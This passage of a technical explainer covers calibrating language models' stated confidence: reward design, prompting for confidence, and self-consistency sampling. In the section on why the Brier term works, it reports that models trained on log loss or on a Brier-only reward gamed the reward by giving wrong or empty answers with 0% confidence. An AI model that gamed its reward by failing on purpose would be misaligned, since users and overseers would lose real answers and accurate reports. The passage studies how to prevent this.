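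Both models got about 91% of the CommonsenseQA questions right, so the correctness-only model's constant near-certainty happened to be nearly calibrated. The Brier-trained model was underconfident there, with an estimated mean stated confidence of about 61%. On SimpleQA, it got only 12% right, and its estimated mean confidence was about 46%. Its confidence fell much less than its accuracy between the two tests, perhaps because it had learned what success rates were typical of its training questions. It was still better at ranking its answers by confidence, with an AUROC of 0.73 on CommonsenseQA and 0.60 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.50 on both for the correctness-only model.

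The Brier-trained model's confidence also became more coherent. When a model gives different answers to the same question across runs and only one can be right, its confidences in those answers shouldn't add up to more than 100%. The Brier-trained model's sums clustered around 100% on HotpotQA. On other tests they exceeded 100%, but by less than the sums from the model trained only for correctness. Damani and colleagues found that weighting repeated answers by the Brier-trained model's confidence gave better results than a plain majority vote.

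Another remedy leaves the answering model unchanged. The researchers trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to read the correctness-only model's solutions and predict which were right. It reached an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, so the solutions contained signs of which answers were likely to be wrong, even though the model that wrote them always reported near-certain confidence. On the other tests, the second model did worse, with an ECE of 0.24 and an AUROC of 0.58.

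### Why the Brier term works

Adding a calibration penalty to the reward might teach a model to fail on purpose, because a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A short calculation shows that the Brier term avoids this.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c. The correctness term earns p on average. The expected Brier penalty, worked out earlier, is (c − p)² + p(1 − p). Subtracting it gives

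expected reward = p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)²

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For example, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.36 if the model states 60% confidence, and an answer with a 30% chance has an expected reward of 0.09 if it states 30%. If the model gives the first answer but states 100% confidence, the expected reward falls to 0.20.

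Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, so honesty is again the best policy for any given answer. The choice between answers is the problem. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an honest report earns

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

on average. For an answer that is sure to be wrong this is 0, and for a coin-flip it is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give an answer it knows to be wrong.

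| Chance that the answer is right | Honest reward with Brier score | Honest reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Under log loss, a model gets more reward by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. Giving correctness more weight reduces the problem but never removes it, because log loss is infinitely steep at zero. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper scoring rule avoids the problem if correctness has enough weight. For the Brier score, a weight of 1 is just enough.

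The prediction held in a small artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was never right. The model trained with log loss soon gave −1 with 0% confidence almost every time, so it had an ECE of 0 and an accuracy of 0. The model trained with the Brier score made real predictions, got 34% right and had an ECE of 0.02.

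On HotpotQA the log-loss version didn't collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE was 0.07, slightly worse than with the Brier score. An incentive to fail on purpose matters only if the model discovers that strategy during training, and the artificial task had made that strategy easy to find.

Removing the correctness term from the reward caused collapse on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues continued training the correctness-only model with the Brier score as the whole reward, and it began giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which maximizes that reward. When they applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. But the AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how confident to be on average without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong.

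Rewarding "I don't know" was less effective. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, a model does better by answering than by abstaining only if its chance of being right is above 50%, so it only needs to learn that one threshold. When this model was then told never to abstain and asked for its confidence, its ECE was 0.31.

### Whether calibration costs accuracy

In the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Damani and colleagues state that the Brier term doesn't reduce accuracy. Their measurements are consistent with that but can't exclude a small loss. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1% with the term and 63.0% without it, with a margin of error of about three points on each figure. In the mathematics runs, it was 72.7% with the term and 72.9% without it.

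Ma and colleagues disagree in an ICML 2026 paper. They trained Qwen3-8B with the same combined reward and report that it reduced accuracy. The size of the loss depends on the baseline, because the model they trained only for correctness was less accurate when the prompt also asked for its confidence.

| Test | Correctness reward, no confidence requested | Correctness reward, confidence requested | Correctness and Brier reward |
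|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 90.4% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.5% | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.2% | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| AMC 2024 | 63.9% | 58.9% | 60.5% |
| Average | 60.4% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

The Brier-trained model also had to state a confidence, so the middle column is the fairer baseline. The model scores 0.9 points lower than that baseline on average, but higher on three of the five tests. It scores lower on the two AIME exams, which have 30 problems each, so the seven-point drop on the 2024 exam is about two problems.

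The loss of accuracy was more consistent in their other runs. The Brier-trained version was less accurate on all three programming tests, by 3 points on average. For two further models, Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, it was less accurate on all five mathematics tests, by an average of 4.5 and 3.5 points respectively. If the baselines in these runs weren't asked for their confidence, the prompt could explain some of the difference.

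### A conflict between gradients

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the aims of accuracy and calibration conflict. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, each along a gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest. They show that when a model is overconfident on a question but has higher confidence in its right responses than in its wrong ones, the gradient for accuracy points partly against the gradient for calibration. A step towards accuracy makes the right responses more common, and because those have higher confidence, the model's mean confidence rises when it was already too high.

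The proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, although the same training step raises it. Suppose right responses have an average confidence of 95%, wrong ones 85%, and 40% of responses are right. Mean confidence is then 89%, 49 points above accuracy. If training raises the share of right responses to 50%, mean confidence rises to 90%, but the excess falls to 40 points. The excess always falls when right responses become more common and nothing else changes, because confidence can't rise by more than accuracy does. The conflict therefore exists only for an objective that pulls confidence towards the old accuracy.

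GRPO creates a more practical conflict because it reinforces or discourages every token of a response, including the reasoning. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, a correctness reward scores them equally and the model learns nothing from them. With the Brier term, the rewards differ whenever the stated confidences do. If seven responses state 20% confidence and one states 10%, the seven each get −0.04 and the one gets −0.01. Training therefore reinforces all the reasoning in the 10% response, even though it led to a wrong answer.

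The strength of this effect depends on whether the differences within each group are divided by their standard deviation, as they are in GRPO as Ma and colleagues describe it. This division gives the wrong response with 10% confidence an advantage of 2.65, exactly what a single right answer among eight would get under a correctness reward. Damani and colleagues left the division out, so the same response would get only 0.026. This might explain why one team found losses and the other didn't, and why the losses on Qwen3-8B were on the AIME exams, where groups with no right answer are most common. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing only the division.

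Whatever the cause, the two theoretical results don't contradict each other. The calculation with p² compares finished models, and shows that none can earn a higher reward than a model that gives its best answer and an honest confidence. It doesn't cover how training produces such a model. An actual run takes a limited number of steps, estimates each one from a few samples, and uses the same weights for reasoning and for confidence. A step that improves one can make the other worse, and the run may end before the model recovers.

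### Separating the rewards, and later methods

Ma and colleagues avoid the interference by giving each part of the response its own reward. The reasoning and the answer get the usual correctness reward. The confidence gets

reward = −|c − t|

where the target t is halfway between the grade of that response (1 or 0) and the share of right responses in its group. Each reward affects only its own tokens, so a low confidence can no longer reinforce the wrong reasoning before it. The resulting model had an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 on the five mathematics tests. The Brier-trained model's ECE was nearly as good, at 0.139, so the gain is mainly the four points of accuracy. When the researchers kept the new target but let the rewards mix again, accuracy dropped to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

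The absolute difference used in this reward isn't a proper scoring rule, although the paper's optimality theorem assumes one. Suppose 60% of the responses in a group are right and the model can't tell which. The target confidence is then 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones. The average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% confidence but only 0.20 for stating 80%. The reward therefore encourages some overconfidence on questions the model usually gets right and, by the same reasoning, some underconfidence on those it usually gets wrong. Squaring the difference would remove this distortion.

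Yaldiz and colleagues train the probability the model gives its answer letter instead of a confidence it states as a number. An added loss term pushes that probability towards 100% when a training response is right and towards an equal split between the options when it is wrong. On CommonsenseQA this lowered the ECE of the smallest model from 0.244 to 0.160 at the same accuracy. However, the loss still trains the model to be overconfident. For a two-option question that the model gets right 60% of the time, the average target is 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. Yaldiz and colleagues accept this because pushing the letter's probability any lower could make the model choose a different option from the one its reasoning supports.

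A further method, from September 2026, changed how the model expresses its confidence. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that a number written as text is hard to train. The model samples the number like any other text, so it varies between runs, and in practice it takes only a few values. If the right confidence is 70% and the model writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its average is correct, but the variation adds 0.01 to its expected squared error. The model can also learn only from the reward for the number it sampled, so the training signal is noisy.

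Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence, and reads the confidence from the model's probabilities for them:

c = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and is not sampled. The training software can calculate exactly how each model weight affects it, so it can reduce the squared error directly. The target mixes the response's own grade with the group's success rate, as in Ma and colleagues' method. When training the answers, CREDO also gives more weight to responses with surprising outcomes, such as confident mistakes. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO gives better accuracy and calibration than the two earlier reward schemes in mathematics and programming.

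An API user would benefit from CREDO only if the provider returned the ratio, because the ratio never appears in the text. A model trained with either of the other two reward schemes writes its confidence in the reply.

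## Asking the model for its confidence

Most users can't change a model's training, but they can choose how to ask for its confidence. Researchers tried this in 2022 and 2023, before today's reasoning models existed. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to state probabilities such as "61%", while Tian and colleagues prompted a model for numbers or for phrases such as "highly likely", without fine-tuning it. Tian and colleagues found that the confidence stated by models trained with RLHF could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. But *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that simply asking for a number still produced overconfidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reports that most of the values Xiong and colleagues collected were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of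 five. Models still show this pattern.

### Writing the request

A plain request might read:

> Solve the problem below. Then give the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. A rating of 70 means that about 7 in 10 answers with that rating would be right. End with two lines, one starting "Answer:" and one starting "Confidence:".

The fixed last lines let a program read both values. The third sentence defines the number, but the model may not use it that way.

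With this prompt, the model gives its confidence in the same reply as its answer. Asking for the confidence in a second request keeps the question from influencing the answer, and also works for answers collected earlier. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the second request contains the question and the model's previous answer, and the model chooses among ten classes from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%). The drawback is the extra computation, because a reasoning model may solve the whole problem again before it rates the answer.

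Asking a model for its confidence before it reasons measures something different from asking afterwards. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimate before reasoning as the chance that the model will solve the question, and the estimate afterwards as the chance that this particular answer is right. If a model solves a problem in 60% of its runs, a calibrated estimate before reasoning is always 60%. Afterwards, it might be 90% in the six runs out of ten where the solution went smoothly and 15% in the other four, which still averages 60%. The earlier estimate helps a user decide whether to pay for an attempt, and the later one helps them decide whether to accept the answer.

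A reasoning model does its hidden reasoning before it writes any of the reply, so asking for its confidence on the first line doesn't produce a forecast made before solving the problem. To get that forecast, the user would need to ask for it in a separate request, without a solution and preferably with reasoning switched off. Finlay and colleagues trained their models to give confidence both before and after solving, so their results don't show that an ordinary model distinguishes between them.

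Words are harder to use than numbers because someone has to convert them into probabilities. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models read the same phrase as a higher probability when it accompanies a statement they believe. People do this too, but much less. Printing a range next to each phrase, as in the ten classes above, removes most of the ambiguity. The choice of format can still affect the results. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, reasoning models lost most of their calibration advantage on factual questions when plain numbers replaced labelled ranges.

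Another option is to ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, so that the model has to consider alternatives. Xiong and colleagues found that this reduced calibration error. With GPT-4, Tian and colleagues found that asking for four candidates lowered the ECE on two datasets and raised it on a third. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that a model can make its probabilities add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, so a correct total doesn't prove good judgement.

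Finally, a different model can do the rating. It may not share the first model's mistakes, but it needs to be good enough to recognise them. A simpler option is to keep the same model and present the answer as someone else's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave higher confidence ratings to answers that appeared in their own turn than to answers that the user supplied.

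### Six ways of asking compared

Del and colleagues tested six ways of asking on three open-weight reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b. They wrote three instructions: a plain request for a number from 1 to 100, one to judge the quality of the reasoning, and one to go by signs of certainty or doubt, such as hedging and self-correction. They tested each instruction both in the original prompt and in a second pass, where a judge read the full reasoning and rated the answer. The table gives the average AUROC.

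| Instruction | When the rating happens | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same reply | 0.732 | 0.772 | 0.700 |
| Quality of the reasoning | Same reply | 0.708 | 0.770 | 0.706 |
| Signs of certainty or doubt | Same reply | 0.694 | 0.761 | 0.714 |
| Plain | Second pass | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Quality of the reasoning | Second pass | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.715 |
| Signs of certainty or doubt | Second pass | 0.676 | 0.720 | 0.680 |

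Simply asking the model to state its confidence in the same reply as its answer scores best in science and within 0.02 of the best elsewhere. The differences look larger in mathematics, but a third of that average comes from the 60 AIME problems. In the main experiment by Del and colleagues, resampling the responses alone gave the mathematics average a standard deviation of 0.026.

Instructing judges in a second pass to look for signs of doubt gave the worst results in all three areas. The judges read the same reasoning under every instruction, so this one must have led them to use it less well. A model may express doubt while checking a correct step and show none when it writes an incorrect one.

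The subject of the question affected AUROC more than the prompt did. With a single stated confidence, the average AUROC was 0.79 for business and engineering questions, 0.75 for physics, 0.64 for history and 0.57 for law. Refining the prompt would do little for a law firm if the model's confidence barely separates right from wrong answers on legal questions.

Mei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with four other prompts: a basic request, an instruction to think step by step, a request for a confidence at every step, and a request for five guesses. On average, neither accuracy nor calibration depended much on the prompt. Reasoning models already work step by step, so telling them to do so adds little. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy and calibration both fell when it had to give five guesses.

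### A second pass that looks for flaws

Mei and colleagues also tested a more demanding review. A model first answered a question and stated its confidence. A fresh session of the same model then read the reasoning and gave a new confidence in the original answer, but wasn't asked to change that answer. The neutral review prompt asked only for a confidence. A stricter prompt also told the model to identify flaws, and the strictest did the same but hid the confidence stated in the first session.

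On three hard benchmarks, the neutral review slightly increased the average ECE. Both searches for flaws reduced it, especially on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but got worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was the best-calibrated model before the review. The share of Claude's confidence ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

A lower ECE after such a review doesn't prove that the model found real flaws. Suppose a model is right on 30% of hard questions and always states 90%. A review that takes 20 points off every rating reduces the ECE from 0.60 to 0.40, even though it lowers confidence equally in right and wrong answers. On easy questions where the model is right 90% of the time, the same review would raise the ECE from 0 to 0.20. Mei and colleagues saw a small increase like this with the strictest review on StrategyQA,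 the easiest of the three benchmarks. They didn't report AUROC, which would show whether the reviews lowered confidence mainly in the wrong answers.

The method also needs reasoning to review, and many providers withhold it. Mei and colleagues left Gemini out of this experiment because it gave too little support for analysing its reasoning. For other models that don't expose their reasoning, they asked for it in the reply, so the reviewer may have read an explanation written for the reader rather than the reasoning the model used. A user of a closed model can do much the same by asking for a worked solution and having a second session check it, though the check can only catch errors that appear in the written solution.

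### Values bunched near the top

Models tend to use very little of the scale when they state their confidence. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for a number from 0 to 100 on three sets of questions. The models used only 15 to 28 different values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 100 in 68% of cases, and GPT-5.2 most often answered 95, in 42% of cases. Not all six were reasoning models, but the reasoning models showed the same pattern.

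Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use "confidence prior" to mean the distribution of confidence values a model states before reinforcement learning. They sampled ten responses per mathematics problem from Qwen3-8B and two other small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and the values were concentrated near the top of the scale for both right and wrong answers.

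The bunching tends to persist through training, even when the reward penalises miscalibration. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the combined correctness and Brier reward of Damani and colleagues. The ECE fell, but the AUROC didn't rise, and the model kept using only a few values. They show that this happens for the same reason that likely answers crowd out rarer ones. The push towards each value is its advantage multiplied by the probability that the model writes it, so a value the model hardly ever writes gets hardly any push, however good it would be. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 98 of 100 replies and 30% in the other two. Under the Brier score, the push towards 30% is about a thirteenth of what it would be if the model used each number half the time. Wang and colleagues therefore teach the model to use a wider range of values before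 reinforcement learning starts.

Fan and colleagues measure bunching by the effective number of values, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each value's share of the answers. A model that gives 95 half the time and 100 the other half has an effective number of 2. All the verbalised methods they tested had effective numbers below 10, as did the untrained base model. In the tests by Dai and Wang, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 17 different values, but it gave one of them so often that its effective number was below about 2.1.

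Users can detect bunching by counting how often each confidence value occurs. Bunching matters most when they need a ranking. If a model reports a confidence of 95 for 90% of an insurer's claims and lower values for the rest, the insurer can identify the most doubtful tenth. To review a fifth, it has to pick another tenth at random from the claims rated 95.

Changing the scale on which a model reports its confidence might help a little. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, as a ratio to the separation that the model's performance on the task would allow. Moving from a 0–100 to a 0–20 scale raised this ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A 0–5 scale was too coarse. Allowing only values from 60 to 100 didn't spread the replies out, because the models stayed near 100.

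These gains need confirmation, because some of the figures behind them are hard to reconcile. Dai and Wang report that Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the questions it rated 100 and on 78% overall, with an AUROC of 0.79. If these figures came from a single pool of questions, the AUROC could be at most about 0.57, even if the model ranked all its other answers perfectly. Averaging over three datasets may explain part of the gap. The 0–20 scale is easy to try, but users should test it on their own questions.

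### Confident errors, rewording and contradictions

Confidence scores bunched near the top of the scale would do little harm if the model were nearly always right. The simplest check is to measure the model's accuracy at its most common score. In tests by Dai and Wang, GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the questions it rated 95, and Gemini was right on 79% of those it rated 100. It also helps to compare the model's mean confidence on right and wrong answers.

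Comparing easy and hard questions can reveal the same problem. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the Brier term, its success rate was 39.1% lower on the difficult MinervaMath problems than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) kept two models' answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked for the confidence again with equivalent prompts. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average. With a cut-off of 80%, 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer changed, so a cut-off chosen with one prompt shouldn't be used with another. The study is small, but anyone can repeat it by rewording the request for a few hundred stored answers.

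A model can also express high confidence in mutually exclusive answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* had models rate each of the four options in multiple-choice questions. The ratings for each question should have added up to 100%. When the answer appeared as the model's own, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the average total to between 135% and 243%, still above 100%.

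*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) turns such contradictions into formal tests. Besides checking the total, the tests check that no answer is rated more probable than another that follows from it. For example, a model can't consistently be 80% sure that a claim is worth exactly $4,000 and 70% sure that it is worth less than $5,000. The tests need no answer key. If the ratings stay the same when the question is reworded but still break these rules, the paper attributes the inconsistency to the model's beliefs rather than to how they were measured.

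Contradictions between a model's confidence ratings can help correct them. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* found that models' ratings were more coherent on questions they got right. Its method has the model generate alternative answers, then lowers the original confidence according to the model's confidence in those alternatives. In a simplified version, a model that is 80% sure of its own answer, 75% sure of one alternative and 45% sure of another has a total of 200%, so its own answer gets 80/200, or 40%. The paper's method gave better calibration than asking for all the candidates in one prompt, but it requires a separate rating for every alternative.

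### What a stated number reflects

A model's stated confidence could come from an internal estimate or from imitating how people write about confidence. There is evidence for both.

Some evidence for imitation comes from training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) retrieved two sets of training examples for each answer, one resembling the question and answer and the other resembling the statement of confidence. It then estimated which set had more influence on the stated number. In some cases, most clearly for the open model OLMo2-13B, the more influential texts contained words such as "confidence" but were unrelated to the question. Imitation would also explain why models prefer round numbers, which Dai and Wang found they do even on scales with unusual limits, such as 0 to 73.

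Imitation alone can't explain why stated confidence distinguishes right from wrong answers as well as it does, and experiments on models' internals suggest that models actually estimate their confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activations they could read and change. They showed the model a question and its answer, followed by a request for a confidence rating. The rating depended strongly on the activations at the line break just after the answer. When they replaced these with activations from a question on which the model had reported low confidence, its rating fell, although the question and answer in the text were unchanged. The model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows, which means the model had formed an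 estimate before it read the request.

Token probabilities explained only about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, so the estimate wasn't just a copy of them. It was also no more accurate on trivia questions, where Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability of the answer. Most of these experiments suppressed reasoning, but several gave similar results for Magistral Small, a reasoning model. In 2025, Yoon and colleagues had shown that deleting doubts and alternatives from a model's reasoning worsened the calibration of the confidence it then stated.

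A model can have a useful internal estimate and still state a poor number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while measures taken from inside the same models separate right from wrong answers much better. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal state as it wrote its confidence. Before calibration training, the model put most of the probability on high numbers whether its answer was right or wrong. Training shifted many of the wrong answers to low numbers but left most of the model's internal representations intact. They conclude that training improved how the model expresses a signal it already had. On this account, both explanations are partly right, because the model has its own estimate but expresses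 it through habits of number use learned from text.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes a third interpretation, that the number mainly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, answered questions from four benchmarks and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer and reasoning again and chose either to send the answer to a user or to say "I don't know". In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the confidence rating predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The median difference in AUROC was 0.16.

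This result alone doesn't establish the interpretation. If a model withheld every answer that it estimated had less than a 60% chance of being correct, its confidence would predict the choice perfectly, even if those estimates predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran tested for this in four models without reasoning by removing the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49). The test is less conclusive for reasoning models, because the probability of their final answer token is a poor measure of the evidence for the answer.

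The models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination, by 5 to 26 percentage points, so a model's willingness to commit to an answer is some evidence that the answer is right. But if Kumaran is right that a model's confidence rating and its reply to "Are you sure?" draw on the same internal state, a "yes" after a rating of 95% isn't independent confirmation.

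## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

A confidence rating usually describes a single chain of reasoning. Asking the same question again produces a new chain. If the question has only one right answer and the two chains end in different answers, at least one answer is wrong.

### The procedure

To measure self-consistency, the user sends the same prompt K times, extracts the final answer from each reply and groups the answers that mean the same. The largest group's answer becomes the final answer, and that group's share of the K replies is the confidence. If two groups tie for largest, Del and colleagues pick one at random.

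Each sample needs its own request. If a model writes ten answers in one reply, the earlier ones influence the later ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence of confidence. The settings also have to stay fixed, because a lower temperature makes samples agree more often. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at a temperature of 1 and their two other models at 0.6, following the developers' recommendations, so 80% agreement may not mean the same thing for all three.

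The user also needs a rule for replies that contain no answer. If three of ten replies run out of tokens and the other seven agree, the score is 100% if the user drops the three and 70% if the user counts them as disagreement. Counting them as disagreement seems safer, since running out of tokens often indicates a hard question, but using the same rule in the test and in practice matters more.

Taking the majority answer also improves accuracy a little. With eight samples, average accuracy in the tests by Del and colleagues rose from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics, from 79.1% to 81.0% in science and from 65.9% to 67.7% in the humanities. Two samples brought no improvement, because when they disagree the vote is tied and the choice between them is random.

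### Grouping answers that mean the same

Grouping is easy when the answers are option letters or numbers, since a program only has to recognise that forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 are equal. Free-form answers are harder to group. "The damage predates the policy" and "cover began after the leak" share hardly any words but may lead to the same decision on an insurance claim.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) puts two such answers in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. "She was born in Paris" entails "she was born in France", but the reverse does not hold, so these count as different answers. A small language model trained to recognise entailment checks each pair in both directions, and ten answers can require checking 45 pairs. On 300 hand-labelled cases, the method was right 92.7% of the time for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, another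 question-answering dataset.

Two-way entailment is strict, so one extra correct detail can separate two answers that a person would treat as equivalent. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two accurate descriptions of what happens when ice is heated, which the entailment check failed to match because their information was in a different order. The paper instead compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts and are similar when the texts have similar meanings. It skips the grouping and uses the average similarity between all pairs of answers as the score. A more recent method, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), keeps the groups but forms them from the distances between embeddings.

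Neither approach is clearly better at grouping answers. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the groups produced by several methods with a human rater's. Groups based on entailment judged by a large language model, entailment judged by a smaller classifier, and embeddings each matched the rater's on roughly 80% to 90% of pairs.

Putting equivalent answers in separate groups makes the model look less sure than it is, and putting different answers in the same group makes it look more sure. The second error is more dangerous for an insurer. The embeddings of "pay $4,000" and "pay $5,000" are probably very close, so a program should extract the amounts and compare them exactly. Where possible, it's better to ask for a short final answer in a fixed format and group the samples by that answer alone.

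### Semantic entropy

The majority share ignores how the remaining answers are distributed. Semantic entropy takes all the groups into account:

H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

where p(g) is the probability of group g. The original method computes p(g) from the model's token probabilities, which most API users can't see. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a discrete version that uses each group's share of the samples instead, so it needs only the answers.

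| How ten answers split | Majority share | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 6, 4 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 |

The third and fourth rows have the same majority share, but the entropy is almost twice as high when the other four answers all differ. Whether the majority answer is then less likely to be right depends on the questions. Scattered answers suggest guessing, but a single common alternative may well be the right answer. Entropy isn't a probability and can exceed 1. It can rank answers, but it must be converted to a probability using past results before anyone can compute an ECE or Brier score. The majority share is a more direct measure of how likely the majority answer is to be right.

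The groups can also show why a model is unsure. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (Nan, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some responses named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others Arthur Meighen, who took over that month. The responses disagreed because the question had two correct answers, not because the model lacked the facts. Nan and colleagues used a second model to read the conflicting responses and label the cause as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the questions labelled ambiguous sharply reduced the disagreement, but clarification had little effect where the label was missing knowledge. For an insurer, a split between two payments may likewise mean that the claim form is unclear, which a clerk can resolve with a phone call.

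### Small samples overstate agreement

The majority share is biased upwards because the largest group is chosen after the answers are counted, and it can be larger than expected by chance. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. Two samples agree half the time, for a score of 100%, and disagree half the time, for a score of 50%. The average score is 75%, although each answer has a probability of only 50%.

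The table gives the expected majority share for three cases.

| The model's answers | True share of the top answer | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, with probabilities of 80% and 20% | 80% | 100% | 84% | 81% | 80% |
| Two, equally likely | 50% | 100% | 75% | 69% | 62% |
| Four, equally likely | 25% | 100% | 63% | 50% | 42% |

The bias is largest where the model is least certain. With ten samples, the bias nearly disappears in the first row, but a model that picks at random among four options still has a measured confidence of 42% instead of 25%. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look overconfident on its hardest questions, even without any effect from training.

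Entropy has the same problem. For two equally likely answers, the true entropy is 0.69, but the average estimate is 0.35 from two samples and 0.64 from ten. Low entropy signals confidence, so underestimating it also makes the model look too sure. *SENECA* (2026), which proposes an estimator for small samples, notes that no estimator of entropy is unbiased in general.

For most users the simplest remedy is to keep K fixed. The bias then affects the test and later use in the same way, so a correction learned from the test will account for it. A cut-off chosen with five samples shouldn't be applied to scores from ten.

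Small samples also produce few distinct scores. With K = 2, the score can only be 50% or 100%, so most comparisons between a right and a wrong answer end in a tie. The AUROC of a two-valued score is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often right answers and wrong answers get the higher value. If the two samples agree for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the AUROC is only 0.65.

### What extra samples add

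Del and colleagues measured how quickly the scores improve with more samples. They tested three open-weight reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Three of the 17 tasks were in mathematics, eight were in science (including health, economics and engineering), and six were in the humanities (including law, business and psychology).

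The models stated a confidence in the same reply as each answer. Del and colleagues averaged it over the samples that gave the majority answer, and combined it with self-consistency in a hybrid score:

hybrid = λ × self-consistency + (1 − λ) × average stated confidence

They set λ to 0.5. If seven of ten samples agree and their stated confidence averages 90%, the hybrid score is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80%. The table gives the average AUROC across models and tasks.

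| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Hybrid | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
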